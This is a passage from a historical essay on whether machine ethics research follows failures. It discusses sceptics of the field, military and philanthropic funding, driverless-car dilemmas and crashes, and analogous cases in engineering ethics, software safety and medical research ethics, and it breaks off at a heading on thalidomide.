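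### Sceptics who thought the work unnecessary

A researcher may stay out of machine ethics because they think it is a mistake, even if they find it interesting and urgent-sounding.

Drew McDermott thought machine ethics was too hard, for reasons already described, but he also thought that much of the work missed the point. In *What Matters to a Machine?* he sorted most of the field's papers into simulations of altruism, ways of proving that a program will not do something unethical, and programs that reason with ethical theories. None of these did much to explain what would make a machine ethical or unethical, which he said any cognitive scientist "would love to know".

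In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that there was little need to teach machines ethics, even if it could be done. Their main example was the driverless car. They argued that society has already settled most of a driver's ethical questions through law, so carmakers need only program the car to obey it. Where the law leaves a choice, the car can follow its owner's values, which an "ethics bot" could learn from the owner's behavior. They thought dilemmas like the trolley problem were so rare that it was a mistake to design around them.

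This argument works well for stop signs, but less well for vaguer duties such as taking reasonable care. The ethics bot also undermines the conclusion, because building a program that infers a person's moral values and acts on them is itself machine ethics.

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins rejected every justification they examined for machine ethics. Machine ethicists say moral machines would prevent harm, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that preventing harm is ordinary safety. A robot lawnmower needs to stop before it hits a child, and calling it moral adds nothing. Machine ethicists also say artificial moral agents are inevitable because robots are moving into hospitals and homes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that people can keep robots away from decisions that need moral judgment, even inside a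 hospital. They proposed a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics.

Several machine ethicists, including the Andersons and Alan Winfield, published a joint set of responses the same year. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied at greater length in *Making Moral Machines* (2021). They concluded that there are strong reasons to keep developing such machines responsibly, and that the useful debate is about where they are appropriate. Allen and colleagues had anticipated part of the dispute in 2006. They wrote that a machine that causes harm in ignorance may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but that this does little to protect the people it hurts. To minimize harm, they argued, the machine has to recognize the possible consequences of its actions and choose accordingly.

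The critics are right about lawnmowers, but their argument is weaker for a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine, because safety engineering cannot settle whether the robot should insist. If refusals were rare, the company could sensibly have the robot call a nurse every time, but this would be expensive if they happened three times a day.

A failure would probably not persuade these critics to support machine ethics. After a bad accident, the Etzionis would probably ask for better laws, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins for better safety engineering or fewer robots. Harm would then lead to plenty of work, but little of it in machine ethics. The critics' objections cannot explain why the field was neglected in 2004, because they were writing more than a decade later, when it had become prominent enough to attack.

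The founders' accounts are also a poor sample for testing whether researchers found the subject boring, because people who are bored by a field seldom write articles about it. The evidence of interest is clearer, at least among philosophers. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, an article in the magazine Philosophy Now, the Andersons argued that programming ethics could lead to new ethical theories, and they quoted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "AI makes Philosophy honest". It is harder to know how many computer scientists shared this interest.

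### Who paid

Military money reached machine ethics early. From 2006 the US Army funded Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, to study how an armed robot could obey the laws of war. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a component that checks each proposed use of force against a set of prohibitions and blocks any that breaks them. A second component would restrict the robot's weapons if it caused more harm than it had predicted. Arkin published the design as a technical report in 2007 and a book in 2009. (Wallach and Allen noticed that Amazon ranked the book 35th in home security.)

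Arkin had human failures in mind. His 2007 report cited an Army survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines questioned in Iraq agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Arkin argued that a robot, which feels no fear or anger, might eventually behave better. He was using people's misconduct as an argument for building ethical machines, whereas the claim that harm drives machine ethics usually assumes that the machines do the harm.

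Interest in armed robots was spreading. In a New York Times article that Wallach and Allen noted in November 2010, Arkin said that 56 countries had military robotics programmes. In 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a policy requiring that people be able to exercise appropriate judgment over autonomous weapons. A coalition of campaign groups began calling for a ban on these weapons in 2013, and governments met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss one in May 2014.

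That same month the US Office of Naval Research announced the largest grant the field had seen. Wikipedia's article on machine ethics puts the total at $7.5 million over five years, for university research on machine ethics in autonomous robots. Five universities shared the money. An equal split would have given each about $300,000 a year, enough for a small team.

The timing is consistent with a response to threatened regulation, but the campaign for a ban cannot be the whole explanation. Paul Bello, who ran the Navy office's cognitive science programme, had co-written a paper on ethical robots and formal logic for the 2005 symposium. One of his co-authors, Selmer Bringsjord, was among the researchers who received the grant. This fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows, with Bello as a possible policy entrepreneur. Armed forces also have a particular need as customers, because they cannot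 lawfully use a robot that cannot follow the laws of war, and those laws bind them whether or not a new treaty passes.

The next large sum came from people worried about the far future. In January 2015 the businessman Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. In July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. The funding followed a run of warnings about superintelligence, including a bestselling book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom the year before, rather than an accident. These donors gave money because the outcome might be so bad, even though it was supposedly distant.

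Most of the projects were AI safety research, but some were clearly machine ethics. Vincent Conitzer received one of the grants to study how to build ethics into AI. Another went to Wallach, who described how it came about in his 2018 talk. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, had begun to speak of "value alignment", which at first meant having machines learn human values by observing human behaviour. Wallach told him that this sounded like a bottom-up approach to machine ethics. According to Wallach, Russell had no idea what that meant. The two then set up a project together and used some of Musk's money to hold three workshops for leaders from several fields, most of whom had never met each other before.

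Wallach regarded value alignment as "just another form of machine ethics" that its proponents had reinvented after philosophers had worked on it for ten years. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he distinguished the two more, saying that machine ethicists had started from fairly basic machines that meet situations their designers could not predict, whereas the approach that became value alignment presumed a very intelligent system from the start. The amount of money machine ethics received in 2015 therefore depends on whether value alignment is counted as part of it.

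Grant records are more reliable than recollections for dates and sums, which were written down at the time and cannot be embellished later. They are much less informative about motives, because applicants and funders both describe the work in whatever terms will justify it. They also miss most low-cost work, such as papers that philosophers write on a university salary, and work that companies pay their own engineers to do. The Navy and Future of Life grants show that funders sometimes paid for machine ethics before any publicly known death caused by a machine's bad decision, but they cannot show how much more, if anything, funders would have paid after a disaster.

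### Driverless cars

Driverless cars allow a closer look at the order of events, because the research, the rules and the first deaths all have dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | The philosopher Patrick Lin publishes an essay on the ethics of driverless cars in The Atlantic |
| October 2015 | Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan release early survey results on whom such cars should save |
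| May 2016 | A Tesla driver using Autopilot dies in Florida |
| June 2016 | The full surveys appear in Science, and researchers at MIT open the Moral Machine website; on the 30th the public learns of the Tesla death |
| September 2016 | Germany's transport minister appoints an ethics commission |
| June 2017 | The commission publishes its 20 rules |
| March 2018 | An Uber test car kills Elaine Herzberg in Arizona |
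| October 2018 | The Moral Machine results appear in Nature |

The worry about liability is older still. In December 2008 Wallach read aloud a passage from *Moral Machines*, his book with Allen, which also appears in Wallach (2010). In the passage, Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, imagines that computers drive half the cars in America and annual road deaths fall from about 42,000 to 31,000. He asks whether the companies would be rewarded or face ten thousand lawsuits. Wallach and Allen expected the companies to protect themselves with existing laws and insurance, and by lobbying for new laws. If they were right, firms could have taken liability seriously ten years before the Uber crash without turning to ethics research.

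Academic research on the cars' moral choices also came before the deaths, when hardly anyone could yet buy such a car. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed nearly 2,000 Americans. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to buy a car that would protect them, and many opposed a law that would force cars to minimize deaths.

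The Moral Machine website turned such dilemmas into a game. Visitors saw a car with failed brakes and chose who should die, and they made almost 40 million decisions. On average they preferred to save people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Wallach disliked applying trolley problems to cars, and he also disliked that the website had taken its name from his book.

The surveys date from 2015, before the Tesla death, so it cannot have prompted this work. The death was also a poor example of the problem, because a car that does not detect an impending collision has no dilemma to resolve. According to ANZ Bluenotes (2017), the car failed to stop when a truck turned across its path, and Tesla told investigators that the automatic braking system, not Autopilot, was at fault. One commentator thought the car had mistaken the truck for an overhead bridge.

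The German commission is better evidence that regulation drives this work. The government changed its traffic law in 2017 to allow highly automated cars on the road and needed principles to go with the change. The commission ruled that in an unavoidable accident a car must not choose between victims by age, sex or other personal features. It also held that programmers cannot settle genuine life-and-death dilemmas in advance. The first rule contradicts the preferences of most Moral Machine visitors, which were published 16 months later. The commission started work after the Tesla death, which may have added urgency, but the arrival of highly automated cars seems enough to explain why the government wanted principles.

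The order of events is evidence against the strong claim that nobody works on machine ethics until somebody gets hurt. It is weaker evidence against the claim that most researchers and nearly all companies wait, because surveys and a website are cheap and academics did most of the work. The trolley studies flourished when very few people had ridden in a driverless car, which gives some support to the rival hypothesis, from the blog Overcoming Bias, that people find robot ethics most appealing while robots are still rare.

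The Uber crash had little to do with the dilemmas in those studies. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. American accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's own computer was driving, and the backup driver was looking at a phone.

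Better answers to the trolley problem would not have saved her. But the investigators also found that Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before hard braking, so that the car would not brake sharply at every false alarm. The engineers had thus made an ethical decision in advance about how much risk to impose on people in the road in return for less unnecessary braking. That decision was not among the choices that visitors to the Moral Machine website had to consider.

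## Historical cases in engineering and computing

Engineering has a much longer record of disasters than machine ethics, and engineers often credit those disasters with making their profession more ethical. In popular accounts, a bridge collapse led to Canada's engineers' oath, a school explosion led Texas to license engineers, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger made engineering ethics a subject. The dates support some of these accounts much better than others, and most of what followed the disasters was not research.

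### The Quebec Bridge, the iron ring and the first codes

On 29 August 1907 a half-built bridge over the St Lawrence River near Quebec City collapsed, killing about 75 workers, many of them Mohawk men from Kahnawake. A Royal Commission found that the lower chords, the long steel members along the bottom of the structure, had failed because of their defective design (*Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907*, Structure magazine). Several engineers had ignored or disputed the workers' concerns, according to Engineers Canada's *100 years of the iron ring* (2025).

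Herbert Haultain, a mining engineer and professor at the University of Toronto, proposed an oath for new engineers in 1922. Rudyard Kipling wrote the text, and the first six graduates took the oath in Montreal on 25 April 1925. Each received an iron ring to wear on the little finger of the working hand, as Canadian engineers still do.

Engineers Canada explains the oath as Haultain's attempt to prevent another such disaster. That may have been his motive, but he proposed the oath 15 years after the collapse, and more workers had died in 1916, when the replacement bridge's centre span fell. Kipling's text also called for unity among engineers, an aim that did not depend on the collapse. Many people link the ring more closely to the disaster, believing that the first rings came from the wreckage of a bridge, but The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Iron Ring* calls this a misconception. The collapse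 led to technical research, starting with the Royal Commission's own, but the ethical response took the form of a ceremony.

American societies of consulting, electrical, chemical, mechanical and civil engineers all drafted codes of ethics between 1911 and 1914. A broader version of the story credits bridge failures with these first codes, and the timing fits. But *The Birth of a Discipline*, a history of engineering ethics, says the societies were following the model of Britain's civil engineers. Bridge failures are also a less likely explanation for the codes of electrical and chemical engineers, who do not build bridges.

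An earlier bridge disaster had no such effect. In December 1876, a railway bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, collapsed under a train and killed about 90 people. In 1877, the American Society of Civil Engineers resolved that it would be inexpedient to instruct its members in their private professional duties, and it did not adopt a code of ethics until 1914.

Engineers' wish for status may explain the codes better. American doctors had adopted a code in 1847, and having one helps an occupation present itself as a profession. A more cynical view is that the codes protected engineers and their employers at the public's expense. The philosopher Michael Davis (2001), in *Three myths about codes of engineering ethics*, counts it as a myth that the earliest codes put loyalty to clients and employers ahead of the public interest. Sadowski, in *Critique of Codes of Ethics*, sees obvious connections between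 professions and the old guilds but doubts that anyone wrote the codes to deceive. Even if both are right, engineers could still have wanted the status, since a code that protects the public also makes the profession look good.

The codes changed more substantially in the mid-1970s, almost 70 years after the Quebec collapse. According to the encyclopedia article *Engineering Ethics*, many engineers by then thought that a promise to show "due regard" for the public was too weak, and nearly all the societies revised their codes to put public safety first.

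### New London and the licensing of engineers

The school explosion at New London, Texas, more plausibly led to change. Early in 1937 the town's school board cancelled its gas contract to save money and tapped a pipeline of casinghead gas, a by-product of oil wells, according to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *New London Texas School Explosion*. The gas had no warning smell, so nobody noticed it collecting beneath the school and inside the walls. It exploded on 18 March and killed nearly 300 people, most of them children.

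The state responded quickly with a law requiring suppliers to add a strong smell to natural gas so that people could detect leaks. Another law barred anyone without a licence from practising engineering. The legislature passed the licensing law as an emergency measure, and the governor signed it on 28 May, ten weeks after the explosion, according to *The Texas Engineering License* (2013).

The smell dealt directly with the cause of the disaster. Licensing was less clearly related to the cause, because the school board chose to switch pipelines. But many people thought poor engineering was partly to blame, and SNAC's *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, an archival note, attributes the licensing law to public pressure.

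Licensing also predated the New London explosion. Luna (2020), in *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, traces it to Wyoming, which began licensing engineers in 1907 because people with no engineering background were filing mining permits. By the time of the explosion, 40 states licensed at least some engineers. Luna names only two disasters that prompted licensing laws: the New London explosion and the 1928 failure of California's St Francis Dam, which killed an estimated 400 people.

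Both disasters seem to have made the laws pass faster. Luna notes that other states sometimes discussed similar acts for more than four years before passing them. But nearly every state had a licensing law by 1947, so Texas would probably have passed one within about ten years anyway. This fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows.

Engineers also stood to gain from the law, because it reserved the title "engineer" and a licence keeps out competitors. According to the Texas Board of Architectural Examiners, the same legislature created a licensing board for architects after the explosion. Legislators may have thought that bad building design had contributed, but more than one profession seems to have benefited from the same opportunity. Public alarm helps to explain why Texas acted in ten weeks, and professional self-interest why licensing spread to states that had no disaster, but neither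 required any research in ethics.

### The Pinto, Challenger and a field that already existed

The Ford Pinto was a small car with a fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it and start a fire. In 1977 the magazine Mother Jones accused Ford of calculating that it would be cheaper to let people burn than to fix the car. Ford recalled 1.5 million cars the following year.

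The Pinto became a standard example of a company putting a price on its customers' lives, but the popular account is partly wrong. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford prepared the notorious calculation for federal regulators. It estimated the losses to society, rather than Ford's own legal bills, from rollover fires in American vehicles in general. It did not cover fires in cars hit from behind.

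Engineering ethics was under way before the Pinto scandal. *Learning to Teach Engineering Ethics* (Davis, 2024), a memoir by Michael Davis, who entered the field in 1984, dates the ethics centre at the Illinois Institute of Technology to 1976, the year before the Mother Jones article. A bibliography of the subject followed in 1980 and a textbook in 1983. The philosopher Richard De George published a paper on the Pinto in 1981. By Davis's account, De George argued that engineers should do what their managers told them, and that they seldom knew enough about the context to see an ethical issue.

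Much of the early money for engineering ethics came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic science outside medicine. Rachelle Hollander joined the NSF in 1975 to help start its ethics programme. In *Musings on Engineering Ethics at the US National Science Foundation*, she traces the programme to staff in the biological sciences who expected new developments in biology to raise questions for society. The programme made its first grants in 1976. Of the 172 projects it funded by 1987, Hollander and a colleague classified 15 as engineering ethics and another 25 as work on hazards.

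Scandals prompted some of the early work. In the early 1980s, newspapers reported on conflicts of interest at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. An engineer in Omaha thought the reports reflected badly on her profession, so she collected the documents and proposed teaching material on the subject, which Davis helped write. The society also amended its code.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers had warned against launching in the cold, and a manager had told one of them to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. By coincidence, Davis had presented a nearly finished paper on the authority of professional codes the day before the disaster.

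Davis spent that summer writing teaching material on codes of ethics. The finished text, Luegenbiehl and Davis's *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, opens with Challenger. Davis chose the case because it was well documented and dramatic, it troubled engineers, and the codes seemed to offer the people involved some useful advice. These are good reasons to teach a case, but they might also lead students to think the field began with it, even though the text reprints codes from 1912 and 1914 at the back.

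The disaster did not even guarantee a market for such material. The publisher lost interest because earlier titles in the series had sold badly. Davis turned half the text into an article, which appeared in 1991 and became common reading in professional ethics courses.

Challenger did lead indirectly to some research. In the autumn of 1986 Davis taught a class about the disaster and assigned De George's paper. Afterwards he wondered whether studying ethics was good for engineers if their only choices at work were to obey or be fired. He and his colleague Vivian Weil surveyed nearly a hundred former students, most of whom said the course had helped them, but Weil later lost the results. They then got foundation funding to interview 30 engineers and 30 managers, and finished the study in 1990. At every company they visited, engineers seemed to have the final word on safety.

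Companies that let ethicists ask questions may be better than average, and they may have become more careful after Challenger. Even so, Davis later found that the study was the only significant empirical one of how engineers and managers worked together. The field had existed for a decade without one. This gives some support to the claim that failures drive research, though a single study is a modest result for such a famous disaster.

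### Ethics as a degree requirement

Accreditation did more than any disaster to make ethics a normal part of an engineering degree. American engineering schools want accreditation because it affects whether graduates can get licences and whether students can get federal loans. The body that accredits them, now called ABET, first mentioned ethics in its guidelines in 1974, in a footnote about design courses. In 1979 it added that engineers needed an understanding of ethical considerations. Criteria adopted in 1996 required schools to show that their graduates understood professional and ethical responsibility.

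Hollander reports that the new criteria led many engineering departments to look for colleagues who could help them teach ethics. The National Academy of Engineering also credits the requirement with getting schools to teach ethics. Loui (2024), an electrical engineer who taught the subject, thinks it became institutionalized in the middle of the following decade, when the NSF launched a programme for ethics education and engineering teachers formed an ethics committee. The NSF programme made 89 grants between 2007 and 2013.

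Accreditation is regulatory pressure in a broad sense, since a school that ignores it can lose students and money. But it is hard to find a failure that prompted the ethics requirements. The accreditors' records contain little explanation of why they added ethics in the 1970s. Engineers had been protesting about the social effects of technology since the 1960s, and the new academic field was forming at the same time, so either could have influenced them. Japan added ethics to its accreditation criteria in 2002, after its government set out to make Japanese engineers more competitive internationally. By 2005, about three-quarters of the institutions in one survey offered courses in engineering ethics.

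However, a school can satisfy such a requirement with little change to its courses. In 1988, two professors of mechanical engineering came to Davis's centre because they wanted to teach ethics in their thermodynamics courses, but neither would give up even one day of thermodynamics for it. They and the philosophers eventually settled on adding ethical choices to ordinary homework problems. Close to 4,000 students filled out questionnaires about courses that used this approach. They overwhelmingly welcomed it, though many professors had expected otherwise, so boredom may have been less of an obstacle than teachers assumed. Davis admits that the questionnaires could not show that the students had learned any ethics. Hollander notes that there is still considerable controversy over whether ethics courses for undergraduate engineers work.

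### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 accidents are probably the closest historical parallel to an AI system failure. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses, killing some and seriously injuring others. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what went wrong in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

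The machine's maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had left out some of the hardware safety devices used in its previous model, the Therac-20, and relied on software instead. One programmer had developed the software over several years, reusing parts of older programs. The Therac-20 contained one of the same errors, but its hardware kept the error from injuring anyone.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for the number.

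AECL was also slow to learn from the accidents. In February 1986 it told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although a patient in Georgia had sued it the previous autumn over an overdose. In March and April the machine overdosed two patients in Tyler, Texas, and the second accident led to the discovery of a software error. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective in May. After the sixth overdose, in January 1987, the FDA asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. That July AECL completed a repair plan that included independent hardware protection and more than 20 software changes.

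Research on software safety had begun before any of this. Aerospace engineers developed system safety as a discipline in the 1950s for intercontinental missiles. Nancy Leveson, who became the leading researcher on software safety, got involved in the early 1980s. She told MIT News (*Q&A with Nancy Leveson*) that about a week into her first academic job, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft phoned for help with a new torpedo that had 15 microprocessors. Hughes did not know how to handle the software and could not find anyone else willing to help. The engineer was trying to prevent an accident rather than responding to one. Few academics seem to have been interested until a company asked, which suggests that a customer with a dangerous product can start a line of research even when no failure has occurred.

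The Therac-25 gave the new field its most famous case. But Leveson and Turner published their study more than six years after the last overdose, and had to piece it together from lawsuits and government files. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner also write that companies' fear of liability and lost business makes it hard to learn the details of serious engineering mistakes. Liability gives a company a reason to make its own machine safer, but it can also work against research by encouraging the company to hide evidence that others need to improve theirs.

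The lessons did not spread far. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson's review *The Therac-25* (2017) called the FDA's original response impressive but its later follow-through weak. Radiation overdoses were still happening, and engineers in many industries were still replacing hardware protection with software. Leveson also warned that standards can limit what companies do about safety, because some feel they have met their legal and moral responsibilities once they comply.

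### Computer ethics without a disaster

Computer ethics is usually traced to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT who worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. His books *Cybernetics* (1948) and *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) discussed the ethical problems of automatic machines when very few computers existed and none had yet caused a disaster. But he wrote them soon after the war, and he had publicly refused to help with research on guided missiles after the atomic bombing of Japan.

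The academic field began only about 25 years after Wiener's books, and it grew out of teaching rather than an accident. In 1976 Walter Maner noticed in his medical ethics course that ethical problems became harder when computers were involved, and he named the new subject "computer ethics". Deborah Johnson published the first major textbook in 1985. In an essay that same year, James Moor, who later devised the four kinds of ethical robot, argued that computers create "policy vacuums" by letting people do things for which nobody has yet made rules. On this view, new abilities are enough to create ethical work, even if nobody gets hurt.

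Rules for computing professionals were closer to a response to harm. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, adopted its first code of ethics in 1973. Donn Parker, who studied computer crime, led the committee that wrote it. But computer crime was a growing problem rather than a single disaster.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of very small structures, shows that concern about possible harm can lead to research funding on a larger scale, even without an injury to prompt it. Hollander recalls that public concern about the technology's potential dangers strengthened the NSF's interest in its social and ethical effects. From 2005, the foundation supported several centres to study them, including ones at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Part of the money came from a budget for developing nanotechnology, so historians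 and philosophers got funding because the technology itself was well funded.

### Why famous cases mislead

People who write about the history of ethics tend to start with an oath, a law or a university course, and then look for the disaster that caused it. This method can make failures seem influential even if they have no effect.

Suppose 100 industries have a serious accident and 100 similar industries do not, and within ten years 20 in each group set up an ethics programme. The rate is 20% either way, so the accidents made no difference. But a historian who collects examples of accidents followed by ethics programmes will find 20, each with a convincing story. This collection will leave out the 80 industries that had an accident and set up no programme, and the 20 that set one up without an accident.

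Real cases are even easier to misread, because engineering has so many accidents that people can nearly always find one to credit for a change, especially if they accept a long delay between the two. The Texas law came ten weeks after the explosion, while the Canadian oath came almost 18 years after the bridge collapsed, yet people describe both accidents as causes.

The US Navy created a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. According to Leveson, the Navy had not lost any submarine in the programme by 2017. This case is weaker evidence that disasters lead to reform than it first seems, because the Navy had lost a submarine every three years on average before then, and none of those losses had led to SUBSAFE. The earlier losses may have built up pressure for the programme, but most of them would count as failures without a comparable response.

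Medical radiation has a similar history. Leveson and Turner quote a physicist who mentioned serious accidents in Hammersmith and Hamburg in the 1960s, but thought the industry had since become complacent about safety. A history that starts with the Therac-25 would omit these earlier accidents.

The best-known cases are also unusual. Davis chose Challenger partly because it was well documented and dramatic, and most accidents are less so. Accidents that companies keep quiet cannot put pressure on anyone outside the company. The best-known cases therefore probably created more pressure than a typical accident does.

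Selection bias can also exaggerate the case against failures as a driver of research. Historians remember Wiener because computer ethics later became a field. Other people may have published equally early warnings about technologies that turned out to be harmless, or about problems that nobody took up until somebody died. Counting only the successful warnings would make foresight look more effective than it is.

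A better approach would be to list the failures, or the places where a response could have happened, before looking at what followed. Luna's history of engineering licensing comes closest to this because it covers all the states. Forty states licensed engineers before the New London explosion, and Luna attributes only one of their laws, California's, to a disaster. The comparison is still incomplete because Luna does not count the states where an engineering disaster killed people and the legislature did nothing.

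## Historical cases in medicine and biology

One disaster in medicine changed very little at first. During the Second World War, Nazi doctors tortured and killed concentration camp prisoners in experiments. Most American medical researchers carried on as before after this became known, but about 20 years later, much smaller scandals helped to make ethics review of their work compulsory.

### Why the Nuremberg Code changed so little

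In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors of crimes that included immersing prisoners in freezing water, depriving them of oxygen and infecting them with lethal diseases. The judgment set out ten principles for experiments on people, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first principle is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential".

Much American research failed this test. During the war, researchers working for the government had infected psychiatric patients with malaria and tested dysentery vaccines in an orphanage, and many kept working the same way in peacetime. But *Research, Human* (Rothman, 1995) found only a handful of articles before the early 1970s that discussed what the code meant for American research.

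The horror of the crimes seems to have made the Nuremberg Code easier to ignore. The Yale psychiatrist Jay Katz, quoted in MIT Technology Review, summed up the medical profession's view of it as "a good ethics code for barbarians". But according to *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996), the judges meant the code to apply beyond the case before them and did not intend to exempt ordinary hospital research.

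Doctors also distinguished between healthy volunteers and patients. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* draws on interviews with leading researchers of the 1940s and 1950s. Researchers who experimented on healthy people could cite a tradition of asking for consent that went back to yellow fever research around 1900, while those who experimented on the sick worked in a tradition in which patients trusted the doctor to know best.

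American researchers also risked very little by ignoring the code, because it had no legal force and nobody enforced it. In the late 1950s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, considered adopting the code or a similar one. Officials gave up, largely because they could not devise one code that suited every kind of experiment.

### The review rule of 1966

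Popular accounts of American research ethics often start with Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist. In June 1966 he published an article describing 22 studies in which researchers risked their subjects' health or lives, mostly without telling them. In one, researchers withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections, and 25 of the men developed rheumatic fever. Rothman treats the government's new rules on ethics review as a response to the cases Beecher described.

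The Public Health Service, NIH's parent body, issued its first rule on 8 February 1966, four months before Beecher's article appeared. Beecher may have had some influence earlier, because he had presented some of his examples at a conference in 1965 and newspapers reported them. But *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (Frankel, 1972), which draws on interviews with the officials responsible, traces their concern back much further.

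When NIH opened its research hospital in 1953, it required a committee to review every experiment there on healthy volunteers. Officials introduced the review because they had to decide how much risk they could ask healthy people to take, not in response to a scandal. NIH did not impose this requirement on the universities it funded, and few adopted one themselves. In an NIH-funded survey in 1962, only nine of the 52 medical departments that replied had a written procedure for research on people, and only two of those procedures applied to clinical research in general.

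Two events then alarmed James Shannon, the director of NIH. A university surgeon transplanted an animal's kidney into a patient without consulting anybody. Shannon thought the operation could neither help the patient nor teach doctors anything. In July 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 elderly patients without telling them what the cells were. The Public Health Service had helped pay for that study.

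Even so, a group that Shannon asked to look into the problem reported in 1964 that NIH should not be the one to set ethical standards. Shannon found this "wholly unsatisfactory". At a meeting in September 1965, a participant worried that if the Brooklyn case came to court, the Public Health Service would "look pretty bad" for having no system to detect such problems. When a lawsuit followed, the hospital demanded that the Public Health Service take over its defence. The service refused, and the hospital settled.

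The 1966 rule required any institution seeking a Public Health Service grant for research on people to have a committee of the researcher's colleagues review the risks, the benefits and the method of obtaining consent. These committees became known as institutional review boards. The rule had force because NIH was by then paying for 1,500 to 2,000 such projects at outside institutions.

Professional disapproval was much weaker. New York State put the two Brooklyn doctors on probation for a year. But the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments notes that cancer researchers elected one of them, Chester Southam, vice president of their national association in 1967, and he became president a year later.

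Frankel's account supports the claim that harm and liability lead to action, but it also suggests that Beecher's article was less important than its fame implies. The article more likely influenced the FDA, which regulates medical devices as well as medicines. That August, the FDA banned experiments with new drugs on people who had not consented and who stood to gain no treatment from them.

### Tuskegee and the Belmont Report

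In 1932 the Public Health Service began to study untreated syphilis in hundreds of Black men near Tuskegee, Alabama. The researchers led the men to believe they were receiving free medical care. They withheld penicillin even after 1945, and they told draft boards not to conscript the men, in case the army treated them.

As *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* points out, the researchers published the study's findings in medical journals. Doctors could therefore read about the harm for decades, and the Public Health Service kept the study going even while it wrote ethics rules for everyone it funded. It stopped the study only after the journalist Jean Heller reported it to the general public in July 1972. This supports Birkland's view that an event has to reach the public and policymakers to change much.

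The political response was fairly quick. The government issued regulations on human research in May 1974, and Congress passed the National Research Act in July, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. The act created a national commission to develop ethical guidelines. No more than five of its 11 members could be researchers, because its supporters in Congress wanted outsiders to judge the profession.

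The Senate held hearings on a commission in 1968, before the Tuskegee scandal, when the main worry was the power of new medical technology. The scandal then helped the existing proposal pass, as a disaster had done for the licensing of engineers in Texas.

In 1979 the commission's Belmont Report set out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means keeping risks low and benefits high. Justice means sharing both fairly, unlike at Tuskegee, where the men bore the risks of research that benefited other people. The government built the principles into its regulations in 1981, as *Certificates of confidentiality* recounts, and 18 federal agencies had adopted a common set of rules by 2001.

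### How legal duties created a field

The sociologist Bernard Barber predicted that the commission would end a condition of "relative professional neglect and occasional journalistic scandal". The claim about machine ethics describes a similar condition, and Barber was right about the effect of a permanent legal duty.

Every institution that wanted federal money now needed a review board, and the boards needed members, administrators and training. NIH set up an office to supervise them. In 1979 the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, launched a journal called *IRB*, short for "institutional review board".

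The law also raised new questions for scholars, such as how much a patient must understand in order to consent. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects (1978) had by then issued recommendations on research involving fetuses, prisoners, children and people in mental institutions, and each group raised different problems. Scholars also studied the boards themselves. Stark observed three of them at work for *Behind Closed Doors*. Hoffman and Berg examined whether people should be able to sue them in *The Suitability of IRB Liability*. NIH partly funded that article through a university centre for research ethics, and Berg had served on several boards. A legal duty had thus created the subject of the research, helped to create its audience and indirectly funded some of it.

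But the field began before the law. The Hastings Center was founded in 1969, three years before Heller's story. Rothman thinks publicity about earlier abuses drew in philosophers, lawyers and theologians such as Paul Ramsey of Princeton. Ramsey became interested without a legal duty, but the law probably led to far more salaried jobs for people who shared his interest.

The research also tends to follow what the law requires. Review boards check consent forms, but Rothman notes that they rarely visit hospital wards to find out what patients have understood. Record-keeping rules for AI could similarly create a profession but little machine ethics research.

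### Thalidomide and the price of permission to sell

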